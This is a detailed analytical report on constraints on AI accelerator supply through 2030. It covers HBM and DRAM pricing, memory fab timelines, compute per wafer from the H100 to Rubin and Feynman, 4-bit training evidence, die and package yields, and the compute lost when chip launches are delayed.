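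Forecasts in dollars are hard to convert into chips because HBM prices are changing quickly. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. The memory in one Rubin would cost $6,900 to $12,700. At those prices, the $100 billion HBM market that Micron forecast would supply 8 to 14 million Rubins, or about 70 to 130 million H100e. But Micron made its forecast before most of the 2026 price increases, so the market could pass $100 billion with fewer gigabytes than Micron expected.

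### Why ordinary DRAM became the better use of a wafer

Micron had agreed on prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM by December 2025. TrendForce, drawing on press reports, estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM then rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth (东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026)). Together those increases tripled the price in nine months.

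Revenue figures suggest that prices rose even more over a full year. Counterpoint found that third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4% (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets*). That would make the average bit 4.5 times as expensive. Micron, which must estimate its rivals' orders, expects industry shipments to grow by about 25% in 2026. If shipments had grown that much, the average bit would be 3.8 times as expensive.

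A wafer of HBM yields a third as many bits as a wafer of DDR5, so HBM must sell for three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue. At 2027 HBM prices of $24 to $44 per gigabyte, ordinary DRAM brings in equal revenue per wafer if it sells for $8 to $15 per gigabyte, or $6 to $11 if HBM yields only a quarter as many bits. Patel's rough price for phone memory was already $12 per gigabyte in March, before most of the year's increases. By late 2026, ordinary DRAM was therefore probably earning more per wafer than HBM, even before accounting for the extra cost of stacking HBM.

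Micron likewise said on its September call, transcribed by 鲍奕龙 (2026) in *美光电话会*, that it had agreed on much higher prices for most of its 2027 HBM, which narrowed the gap between the profit margins of HBM and ordinary DRAM.

Micron did not move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, although a maker that cared only about the next quarter would have. In the quarter to September, its HBM revenue grew faster than its total revenue, which rose 31%. Since Micron had fixed its 2026 HBM prices in advance, most of the growth in HBM revenue must have come from larger volumes or the move to HBM4.

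Micron had good reasons to hold back from switching from HBM to ordinary DRAM. It had contracts to fulfil, an accelerator designer that loses its memory supply may choose another supplier for the next generation, and high DRAM prices have collapsed before. HBM prices can also catch up. For the fourth quarter, TrendForce expects contract prices to rise 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15% to 20% when HBM is included, implying a faster rise for HBM (第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026)). Its 2027 forecasts for ordinary DRAM add up to a rise of 8% to 31% over the year.

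The shortage is therefore more likely to raise accelerator prices than to reduce HBM output. Even at $12,700, Rubin's memory would cost about a third of what Nvidia charged for a B200, and accelerator buyers have so far paid such increases.

### Long-term contracts

Memory makers traditionally sold on short contracts, but the shortage has let them demand multi-year commitments. By June 2026, Micron had signed 16 such agreements, covering about 20% of its DRAM volume. They typically run to the end of 2030, but those with the car industry generally last three years. Customers must pay for a set quantity whether or not they take it. The largest agreements have a minimum price and a ceiling near the market price of the second quarter of 2026.

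By the end of September, Micron had 26 agreements, which it expected to cover more than 35% of its revenue to 2030. Customers had committed $32 billion, including deposits, and had claimed over 75% of Micron's output for 2027.

These contracts both help and hinder accelerator production. They give Micron more reason to build fabs, because buyers share the risk of a later fall in prices. But they also include buyers of ordinary DRAM, such as carmakers and consumer electronics companies, so Micron cannot freely use those buyers' wafers for HBM. The price ceilings make ordinary DRAM less attractive to produce, because makers earn less than the market price on those sales. Nearly half of the industry's purchases now fall under such ceilings, according to TrendForce.

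### AI's demand for ordinary memory

AI data centres need a great deal of ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that cloud companies have ordered more standard memory modules for general-purpose servers, because AI agents run much of their work on CPUs. These companies also want more HBM, and their orders for standard modules help raise the price of the wafers it needs.

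The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). AI's share may be lower, because some of those agreements are with other industries.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) has a more extreme forecast. It expects DRAM and NAND flash, the memory used for storage, to take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises 50%. Spending on everything else would then have to fall by 9%:

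1.5 × (1 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.91

A fall is hard to reconcile with the orders that TSMC and Broadcom report for 2027. Either total spending will rise faster than TrendForce expects, or memory will take a smaller share of it.

### Phones and PCs

Buyers of cheap phones have lost the most. Patel estimated in March that the cost of the DRAM in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to $150. Apple can pass on part of the increase or accept a smaller profit, but memory is a larger share of a cheap phone's cost, and its maker has less profit to give up. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

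Patel also predicted that total phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. IDC forecasts a much smaller drop in 2026, with phone and PC shipments each down about 14%.

The drop in phone and PC production will free less memory than these numbers suggest. Patel said consumer devices used more than half of all memory. If phones and PCs account for half of DRAM, a 14% fall in their production would free at most 7% of it, and probably less because the phones no longer being made are mostly cheap models with little memory. Memory makers are already moving the wafers to other uses. 蘇 reports that supplies for phones remain tight even as phone production falls, and that the supply of PC memory may shrink in 2027.

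### New memory fabs

Patel traces the shortage to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and stopped building fabs. Prices did not recover strongly until 2025, and a new fab takes about two years to build. In the meantime, Micron bought an existing factory in Taiwan from a company that makes older types of chips.

The Micron dates in the table come from its September 2026 call. The SK Hynix and Samsung dates come from their 2025 announcements and may have changed.

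| Maker | Site | First output or opening |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Cheongju, South Korea (M15X) | 2026 |
| Micron | Singapore, HBM packaging | early 2027 |
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan | significant shipments from mid-2027 |
| Micron | Idaho, first fab | mid-2027 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, South Korea, first fab | 2027 |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea (P5) | 2028 |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan, expansion | end of 2028 |
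| Micron | Idaho, second fab | end of 2028 |
| Micron | New York, first fab | 2030 |

Micron says a new fab usually needs several quarters after its first wafers to contribute significantly to supply, so the first Idaho fab should do so from 2028 and the second from the latter part of 2029. The Hiroshima expansion is mainly for moving to denser generations of DRAM, which raises bits per wafer more than the number of wafers.

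For a training run starting in January 2030, TSMC needs the memory by about August 2029. By then, the second Idaho fab will be contributing little and the New York fab will be contributing nothing. Later in the decade, the supply of EUV machines may also limit how quickly memory makers can equip new fabs.

Micron's supply outlook worsened during 2026. In June it expected supply to improve gradually in 2028. In September it said that supply would be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that it could not see when supply would catch up with demand.

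CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main source of growth outside the three leading companies. According to press reports in 2025, it was developing HBM3, which is two generations behind HBM4. Success would matter greatly to Chinese accelerator designers, who depend on foreign HBM. Epoch AI could not attribute about 38% of HBM supply in the fourth quarter of 2024 to the four large American designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM ahead of US export controls.

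CXMT's effect on the world total will be smaller. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix make about 95% of the world's DRAM, according to Fortune (2026), so even if CXMT and all the other small makers doubled their output, world output would rise by only about 5%. CXMT could still help accelerator production indirectly, by supplying ordinary DRAM for phones and PCs that would otherwise need wafers from those three companies.

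### How fast HBM can grow without taking existing wafers

If all growth in DRAM capacity after 2025 went to HBM, HBM output in 2029 would be about 8.2 times as high as in 2025. This rough calculation assumes that HBM took a fifth of DRAM wafers in 2025 and that total DRAM capacity grows 25% a year, close to Micron's forecast for 2026 shipments. If total capacity in 2025 is 100, with 20 for HBM and 80 for ordinary DRAM, it reaches 244 in 2029, with 164 for HBM and still 80 for ordinary DRAM.

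The amount of HBM needed per H100e depends on the chip. If the average 2025 accelerator carried 90 GB per H100e, a figure between those of the B200 and the B300, and every accelerator in 2028 and 2029 matched Rubin's 33 GB, the memory needed per H100e would fall by a factor of 2.7.

| HBM output compared with 2025 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for compute sales to grow 2.5× a year | 5.7× | 14× |
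| Available at a trade ratio of 3 | 5.8× | 8.2× |
| Available if the ratio rises to 4 | 4.3× | 6.2× |

Memory could thus roughly keep up with the current trend through 2028 if the trade ratio stayed at 3, but not through 2029. From 2025 to 2029, the available HBM would let compute sales grow about 2.2-fold a year at a ratio of 3, or 2.0-fold at a ratio of 4. If HBM took 15% or 25% of wafers in 2025 instead of 20%, the rate at a ratio of 3 would change only modestly, to 2.3-fold or 2.1-fold. Even if the new fabs raised DRAM growth to 35% a year from 2027, the rate would be about 2.4-fold.

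Ordinary DRAM will not stay at its 2025 level, because AI servers need more of it every year. Phones and PCs could offset some of this by using less, but the 7% of DRAM they might free up in 2026 would add HBM equal to only about a third of 2025's output. Growth of 2.5-fold a year through 2029 would require much deeper cuts in memory for other products, or accelerators that do much more arithmetic per gigabyte than Rubin.

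## Compute per chip from Blackwell to Rubin and after

A Rubin GPU multiplies 8-bit numbers 3.5 times as fast as a B200, with the same number of logic dies. The B200 was 2.5 times as fast as the H100, mostly because Nvidia put two dies in each package instead of one. If wafer supply limits production, a forecast should count only the improvement per die, because adding a die uses more wafer area.

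### Specifications and roadmap

The speeds below are in dense petaFLOP/s per package. Most figures for shipping chips come from Nvidia's tables, including those for Blackwell, the GB200 and Rubin. Nvidia's table omits Rubin's power, so that figure comes from AgentWiki, a weaker source. *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026) dates the first volume shipments to August 2026.

| Chip | Logic dies | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | HBM | HBM bandwidth | Maximum power | Shipping |
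|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W | 2022 |
| B200 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W | late 2024 |
| B300 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W | 2025 |
| Rubin | 2 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 1,800–2,300 W | August 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra (2025 plan) | 4 | – | 35 | – | 1 TB | 32 TB/s | – | second half of 2027 |
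| Feynman | stacked | – | – | – | custom | – | – | 2028 |

Google's TPUv7 is close to a B200, with about 4.6 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, 192 GB of HBM and a maximum power draw of 960 watts. Amazon's Trainium2 reaches about 1.3 petaFLOP/s.

The speed and bandwidth for Rubin Ultra are the rack totals DatacenterDynamics reported in 2025, divided by 144 packages. The planned chip had twice Rubin's dies and twice its 8-bit speed, so it would have produced no more compute per wafer. Nvidia has since reportedly dropped the four-die package for a "dual-GPU" design (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). If that means two dies, each package will probably be much closer to Rubin in speed. The memory may shrink too, as Nvidia has reportedly tested versions with as little as 192 GB (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of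 Rubin Ultra*).

Nvidia has not published speeds for Feynman. Huang confirmed in 2026 that it will stack GPU dies (heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*), and Jon Peddie Research reports that TSMC will make it on the A16 node. Stacking saves space in the package, which would ease the shortage of CoWoS capacity, but it does not reduce the number of logic wafers needed, because each die still has to be cut from one.

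### Where the speed came from

The next table splits the growth in 8-bit speed into three factors that multiply to the total.

| Source of gain | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies per package | 2.0× | 1.0× |
| Transistors per die | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| 8-bit speed per transistor | 1.0× | 2.2× |
| Total | 2.5× | 3.5× |

Moving from the 5 nm family to N3 let Nvidia fit 336 billion transistors in a Rubin, compared with 208 billion in a B200. Rubin has 224 processing blocks, up from 160 in the full Blackwell design, and Nvidia doubled the work that each block's matrix-multiplying units do per clock cycle. Together, the added blocks and the doubling increase matrix operations per clock cycle by a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of 1.25 probably comes mainly from a higher clock speed.

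Nvidia doubled the matrix units' speed only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*). Rubin's 16-bit speed rose 1.6×, in line with the increase in its transistor count.

The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic, with the same number of transistors and the same 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point speeds. Nvidia achieved this by giving up most of the chip's speed on 8-bit integers and on the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing, and by raising its power by 200 watts (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*).

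Higher power contributed to each generation's speed by running the additional transistors and supporting higher clock speeds. The table does not list power as a fourth factor because that would count the same gain twice. The B200 uses 1.7 times as much power as the H100, and Rubin uses 1.5 to 1.9 times as much as the B200. Speed has grown faster than power, so 8-bit performance per watt rose from 2.8 teraFLOP/s for the H100 to 4.2 for the B200 and between 7.6 and 9.7 for Rubin.

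### Compute from a fixed supply of wafers and memory

Nvidia's recent logic dies are all close to the largest size a lithography machine can expose at once. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each Rubin die at around 800 square millimetres. The table uses that area for every die and gives dense speeds in teraFLOP/s.

| Chip | 16-bit, per mm² | 8-bit, per mm² | 4-bit, per mm² | 16-bit, per GB of HBM | 8-bit, per GB of HBM |
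|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.2 | 2.5 | – | 12 | 25 |
| B200 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 13 | 26 |
| B300 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 9 | 17 |
| Rubin | 2.5 | 10.9 | 21.9 | 14 | 61 |

8-bit compute per unit of logic area rose only 26% from the H100 to the B200, then 250% from the B200 to Rubin. Over the roughly four years from the H100 to Rubin, compute per unit of logic area grew an average of 45% a year at 8 bits and 19% at 16 bits. Rubin's figures slightly overstate its advantage because the calculation leaves out two separate input-output dies that AgentWiki lists in each package.

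Training may not get the full benefit of Rubin's 8-bit speedup because data movement has sped up less than arithmetic. Rubin has 2.4 times Blackwell's memory bandwidth, and its links to other GPUs are 1.7 times as fast, so software has to reuse each piece of data more often to keep the chip busy. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a very large model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, a larger gain than the ratio of their peak speeds would suggest, but this is not a measured result.

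Dylan Patel's estimate that one gigawatt of Rubin needs 55,000 N3 wafers looks high given the die area. About 65 dies of this size fit on a wafer, enough for 32 Rubins if every die works. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubins, or 400,000 per gigawatt. Those would take about 12,500 wafers, or 25,000 if half the dies failed. CPUs and networking chips may account for some of the difference from Patel's figure. Halving his estimate would raise the limit he calculated from EUV machines, 200 gigawatts a year, by more than a third.

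One gigawatt supports 400,000 Rubins at 8.8 H100e each, or 3.5 million H100e in total. That is about three times what a gigawatt of Google's Ironwood chips supplies. Nvidia's design depends on power-management software that lets a site hold up to 40% more GPUs by running them at lower power. Without that increase, the same gigawatt would supply about 2.5 million H100e.

### Misleading comparisons

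In 2025 Huang said that Nvidia would start counting GPUs by die instead of by package, so a rack of 72 Rubin packages became "NVL144" (HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*). In January 2026 Nvidia went back to calling it NVL72, as the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes, without having changed the number of packages.

In 2025, "NVL576" meant one rack with 576 dies, in 144 Rubin Ultra packages of four (heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026)). A year later, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), Nvidia used the name for a system spread over several racks. If the new name counts packages, a forecaster who assumes it still counts dies could miscount the dies by a factor of four.

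Comparing a sparse speed with a dense one can understate a gain as well as inflate it. Nvidia's page for its eight-GPU servers lists an 8-bit speed of 140 petaFLOP/s for Rubin, which is dense, and 72 petaFLOP/s for the B200, which is sparse. Dividing these gives 1.9×, but the B200's dense speed is half its sparse speed, so the dense ratio is 3.9×. This is above 3.5× because Nvidia rates the B200 about 10% lower in these servers than in the GB200.

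Comparisons can also mislead when they mix number formats. Nvidia (2025) advertised four times as much compute per square millimetre for the B300 as for Hopper. That is roughly right if the B300 uses 4 bits and Hopper uses 8, but with both at 8 bits, the gain is 26%. The type of 8-bit number matters too, because Rubin performs 17.5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 0.25 quadrillion on 8-bit integers.

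Early specifications can also change. Nvidia gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second until autumn 2026, when it published final specifications with lower memory and networking speeds (ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026)).

### Whether 4-bit training works

Counting Rubin at its 4-bit speed would double its share of any forecast made in 8-bit compute. Whether that is justified depends on how well developers can train models with such imprecise numbers. A number in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, can take only 15 different values. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor that moves those values into a useful range, but the rounding errors are still large and can build up over a long training run.

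In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model in 4-bit precision on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed close to that of an 8-bit run, though a small gap appeared late in training. The two models did about equally well on most tests, but the 4-bit model was slightly worse at coding. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 4-bit run took 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/700 of Grok 4's training compute.

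A later comparison, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), found more problems when training models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. When every layer of the smaller model used 4 bits, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens. The researchers' best method avoids this by keeping the last 15% of the network in 16-bit. With that method, the final loss was about 1.2% higher than in a full 16-bit run for the smaller model and 0.8% higher for the larger one. Earlier 4-bit methods left wider gaps, but the researchers still see "no definitive solution".

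They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A frontier run may use tens of trillions of tokens, so success in a short test is weak evidence that a method will work in one.

The layers kept in 16-bit are expensive on Rubin because its 16-bit mode is so much slower. If they contain 15% of the arithmetic, the effective peak speed is:

1 ÷ (0.85/35 + 0.15/4) ≈ 16 petaFLOP/s

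This is slightly less than the 17.5 petaFLOP/s Rubin reaches when it does everything at 8 bits. But an 8-bit run may also need some 16-bit layers. With the same 15% in 16-bit, its effective peak would be 11.6 petaFLOP/s, so using 4 bits instead of 8 for the rest would make training about 1.4 times as fast. Running the sensitive layers at 8 bits instead of 16 would raise the 4-bit run's effective peak to 30 petaFLOP/s, but Agrusa and colleagues did not show that this preserves accuracy.

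The higher loss offsets part of this gain. In early studies of how models improve with scale, loss fell roughly as compute to the power of −0.05. By that rule, a loss 0.8% to 1.2% higher is equivalent to using 15% to 21% less compute, which would reduce the gain from 1.4× to between 1.1× and 1.2×.

Measured speedups can be smaller still. Training *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters, was only about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in 16-bit, although Blackwell's peak speed is four to six times higher at 4 bits. Its developers then switched to 16-bit for roughly the last quarter of the planned tokens. Larger models should gain more, because more of their training time goes to the large matrix multiplications that 4-bit arithmetic speeds up.

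Developers can train models mostly in 4-bit, but the public evidence comes from runs far smaller than those at the frontier. A multiplier of 1.0 to 1.4 over 8-bit training is easier to defend than the factor of two in Nvidia's specifications. Leading laboratories may have better unpublished methods.

Lower precision can also add little further growth in compute per chip, since a 2-bit number has only four possible values. Rubin has a 3-bit mode, but it only compresses a model's stored weights, and the multiplication still runs at 8 bits (Ibarra et al.).

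### Growth in compute per wafer through 2030

Nvidia introduces a new architecture about every two years and updates it in between, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Ibarra and colleagues regard Rubin as an update of Blackwell. On that view, Feynman is the only new architecture on the roadmap likely to reach high volume before 2030. Much of Feynman's low-level software will need to be rewritten, so its first buyers may get a smaller share of its peak speed than Rubin's first buyers did.

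The table compares possible output in 2030 with a 2025 average of 2.35 petaFLOP/s per logic die, which is between the H100's 1.98 and Blackwell's 2.5. It assumes that dies stay the same size, yields do not change, and other designers improve as fast as Nvidia.

| Average accelerator made in 2030 | Training compute per wafer, compared with 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Matches Rubin | 3.7× | 30% |
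| 1.6 times Rubin's speed per die | 6.0× | 43% |
| 1.6 times Rubin's speed, plus 1.4× from 4-bit training | 8.3× | 53% |
| 3.5 times Rubin's speed per die | 13× | 67% |

The 1.6× improvement repeats the growth in transistors per die from Blackwell to Rubin. The bottom row repeats Rubin's whole 8-bit gain, which would require another change as large as doubling the speed of Nvidia's matrix units. That is possible, but nothing announced about Feynman supports it yet. A reasonable range for growth in compute per chip is 30% to 55% a year, with a central estimate of about 40%. For runs that stay in 16-bit, growth would be closer to 10% to 20%.

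Much of the gain should come early, as Rubin replaces Blackwell. If the average accelerator made in 2029 only matches Rubin, compute per wafer will still have grown 39% a year since 2025. The compute available to a run that starts in January 2030 therefore depends much more on how quickly Rubin replaces Blackwell than on how fast Feynman is.

The number of wafers accelerators need depends heavily on where in this range the growth of compute per wafer falls. If total leading-edge supply grows 25% a year and compute sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, accelerators would need 43% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2030 if compute per wafer rises 55% a year. If it rises 40% a year, they would need 71%, and at 30% a year they would need slightly more than the entire supply.

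## Yield losses and delays when a new chip enters production

Any estimate of compute per wafer assumes that some fraction of dies will work and that new chips will arrive on schedule. Both assumptions are most likely to be wrong when a chip first enters production. Nvidia's Blackwell was about three months late in 2024 because too few of the first units worked.

### Die yield

A single particle or misprinted line can ruin a die. If these defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A has A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none is:

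Y = exp(−A × D)

The H100's die measures 814 mm², or 8.14 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a common assumption for a mature process, the average die has 0.81 defects and 44% of dies have none. If the die were half the size, 67% would have none. Real yields are usually a little higher than this calculation predicts because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any. A standard correction for moderate clustering raises the 44% to about 50%.

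Nvidia can also sell many of the imperfect dies. Each H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but the main version of the chip uses only 132, so Nvidia can switch off up to 12 faulty ones. Suppose the blocks cover 60% of the die and a defect in one disables only that block. More than 12 faulty blocks on one die would be extremely rare, so in practice only defects in the other 40% of the area ruin the die:

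exp(−0.4 × 0.814) ≈ 72%

A wafer with room for 65 dies would then supply 47 usable ones instead of 29. The yield would be 67% if the blocks covered 50% of the die, and 78% if they covered 70%.

| Defects per square centimetre | Dies with no defects | Usable dies, with spare blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 38% |

New nodes usually start with more defects than mature ones. By this calculation, cutting defect density from 0.2 to 0.1 would produce nearly 40% more usable dies from the same number of wafers. Blackwell avoided most of this risk because it used the same process generation as Hopper, but Feynman will face it because it uses the new A16 node.

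### Package yield

Losses multiply when a package combines several parts. The B200 that TechInsights took apart for its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) had two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. If TSMC assembled such packages from untested parts, and 72% of the dies and 90% of the stacks worked, only 22% of the packages would work:

0.72² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.22

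Manufacturers therefore test dies and stacks before assembly, but the tests miss some faults. Suppose 1% of the parts that pass are still bad, and the packaging step itself succeeds 98% of the time:

0.99¹⁰ × 0.98 ≈ 0.89

About 11 of every 100 packages started would fail. TSMC would throw away about 114 dies and stacks, only 10 of which were faulty to begin with.

TSMC's CoWoS yields were above 98% in May 2026, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). If that figure refers to complete packages like the B200, TSMC must attach each of a B200's ten parts successfully about 99.8% of the time. At 98% per part, only 82% of packages would work.

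If the 98% yield is for complete packages, further improvement could add only about 2% to output. Larger packages could lower the yield again. With the same success rate per part, packages with 30 parts instead of 10 would have a 94% yield, and each failure would waste three times as many parts.

### Blackwell, 2024 to 2025

Accounts of Blackwell's original schedule differ. Shibu (2024), in *'100% Nvidia's Fault'*, says the chip was supposed to ship in the second quarter of 2024. SemiAnalysis had expected production to start in the middle of the third quarter, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's Blackwell fix to bust out billions in Q4*.

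In early August 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Nvidia's upcoming AI chips by three months or more. Large shipments were not expected until the first quarter of 2025 (Wong (2024), in *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*).

The trouble reportedly came from CoWoS-L, which Blackwell was the first product to use. According to 3D InCites, uneven expansion under heat made packages warp and fail. Nvidia reportedly redesigned the top metal layers of the GPU die and the bumps that connect it to the package.

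On 28 August Nvidia confirmed that it had changed a mask used to print its Blackwell chip "to improve production yield" (Oreskovic (2024), *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall*). Chief executive Jensen Huang said the chip's functions had not needed to change. Nvidia's gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% that quarter. AleksandarK, in *NVIDIA Resolves "Blackwell" Yield Issues with New Photomask*, attributes part of the fall to low-yielding Blackwell material that Nvidia had made to meet demand.

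SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had also largely cancelled the B100 and some B200 servers after small initial volumes, and had added a simpler chip called the B200A (CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues*).

In October, Huang said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault. He added that a Blackwell computer needed seven newly designed chips, all entering production at once. The chances of each chip being ready on time multiply, much as package yields do. If each chip independently had a 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance of all seven being ready would be 48%.

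The racks were also delayed. Nvidia's suppliers planned to ship the 72-GPU version in early November 2024, then postponed it to January, and later moved it up to the first week of December, according to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*. By November, there were reports that the racks were overheating. Nvidia told Reuters in response that the design changes were a normal part of development, according to a forum post, *Nvidia Blackwell chips overheating*. The overheating kept many delivered systems out of use for months in early 2025.

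Sales nevertheless grew quickly. In August 2024 Nvidia forecast "several billion dollars" of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025, and it sold about $11 billion. A year after the first racks shipped, it was selling about 1.2 million Blackwell GPUs a quarter. Systems built around the newer B300 brought in two-thirds of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift.

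### Rubin so far

Rubin's start has been smoother. At GTC Taipei in 2026, Nvidia announced that Rubin was in full production and that production shipments would begin in the fall. An announcement of full production is a poor guide to supply, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin revenue by the end of July. In August it forecast $20 billion of Rubin sales for the quarter ending 25 October (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*). It met that forecast, as Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

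Nvidia calls Rubin's production ramp the fastest product ramp in its history (TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*). That is true in dollars, but Nvidia was much larger than when Blackwell launched. Rubin brought in 17% of revenue in its first quarter of sales, compared with about 28% for Blackwell.

Nvidia did not disclose how many Rubins it shipped or their average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). If each GPU brought in $60,000 to $100,000, including its share of the rack, $20 billion in Rubin revenue would equal 200,000 to 330,000 GPUs, or 1.8 to 2.9 million H100e. The price range is a guess based on the cost of Blackwell and the rise in memory prices. Even the low end would be about 40% of the compute the whole industry sold in the last quarter of 2025.

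Nvidia cut the planned memory bandwidth of Rubin from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second, which lowered the speed required of each connection in its eight HBM4 stacks from about 10.7 billion to 9.4 billion transfers a second. More stacks can pass at the lower speed, much as switching off faulty blocks lets Nvidia sell more dies. Nvidia may have made the cut for this reason, but a limit elsewhere in the package could also explain it.

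Nvidia's accounts so far show no yield problem with Rubin like the one Blackwell had. Its gross margin fell only from 75.0% to 74.8% in the first quarter of Rubin sales. Nvidia forecasts a margin of 71% to 72% for the next quarter, but higher memory prices alone could explain that drop.

Installation also seems to have become faster. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies put Rubin systems into service in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell systems took. If every buyer installed chips in one month instead of three, the stock available on a given date would be about 16% larger, assuming it grows 2.5-fold a year. Smaller buyers will probably take longer because they have less experience with these racks.

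Nvidia's next rack, Kyber, which holds 144 packages, may be harder to bring into production. In July it was rumoured to have slipped from 2027 to 2028, and Huang did not address the rumours (Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). As of November, Nvidia had not changed its release dates for the Rubin Ultra and Feynman chips. A late rack might not delay the chips if Nvidia could sell them in an existing rack design.

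### Microsoft's Maia

Custom chips can fall behind schedule before they reach a factory. In June 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft's next Maia accelerator, code-named Braga, would enter mass production at least six months late, in 2026 instead of 2025. The reported causes were unexpected design changes, a staff shortage and high turnover. Microsoft announced the finished chip, the Maia 200, in January 2026.

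A delay at the design stage hurts the buyer more than it hurts world output. TSMC can usually give the wafers and packaging to another customer if it learns of the delay early enough. Microsoft still loses the savings it expected from its own chip, and may have to buy more GPUs from Nvidia.

A fault discovered during production is more expensive. Epoch AI's component data assumes that manufacturers use logic wafers 12 weeks before a chip's sale, so nearly three months' worth of dies may already be in the pipeline when a fault appears. The number that can be saved depends on where the fault is. If only the top metal layers need to change, TSMC can finish partly made wafers with the new mask, but it cannot correct dies that already have the old layers.

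### What a two-quarter delay costs

The amount of compute lost to a delay depends mainly on what the factories do during it. Suppose a new chip provides 1.6 times as much compute per wafer as the old one, as Feynman would if it repeated Rubin's increase in transistors per die. Suppose also that the new chip is due in July 2028 but slips to January 2029, and that a training run starts in January 2030. If installation takes one quarter, the run can use only chips sold by the end of September 2029.

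The table measures compute in arbitrary units. Factories can make 100 units of the old chip in the third quarter of 2028, and their capacity grows 12% a quarter. Buyers already have 500 units, about a third of the final stock, which is roughly consistent with growth of 2.5-fold a year. For simplicity, the factories switch to the new chip all at once.

| Chips sold | On time | Late, old chip continues | Late, capacity idle |
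|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2028 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| July–December 2028 | 339 | 212 | 0 |
| January–September 2029 | 677 | 677 | 677 |
| Total for the run | 1,516 | 1,389 | 1,177 |
| Loss | – | 8% | 22% |

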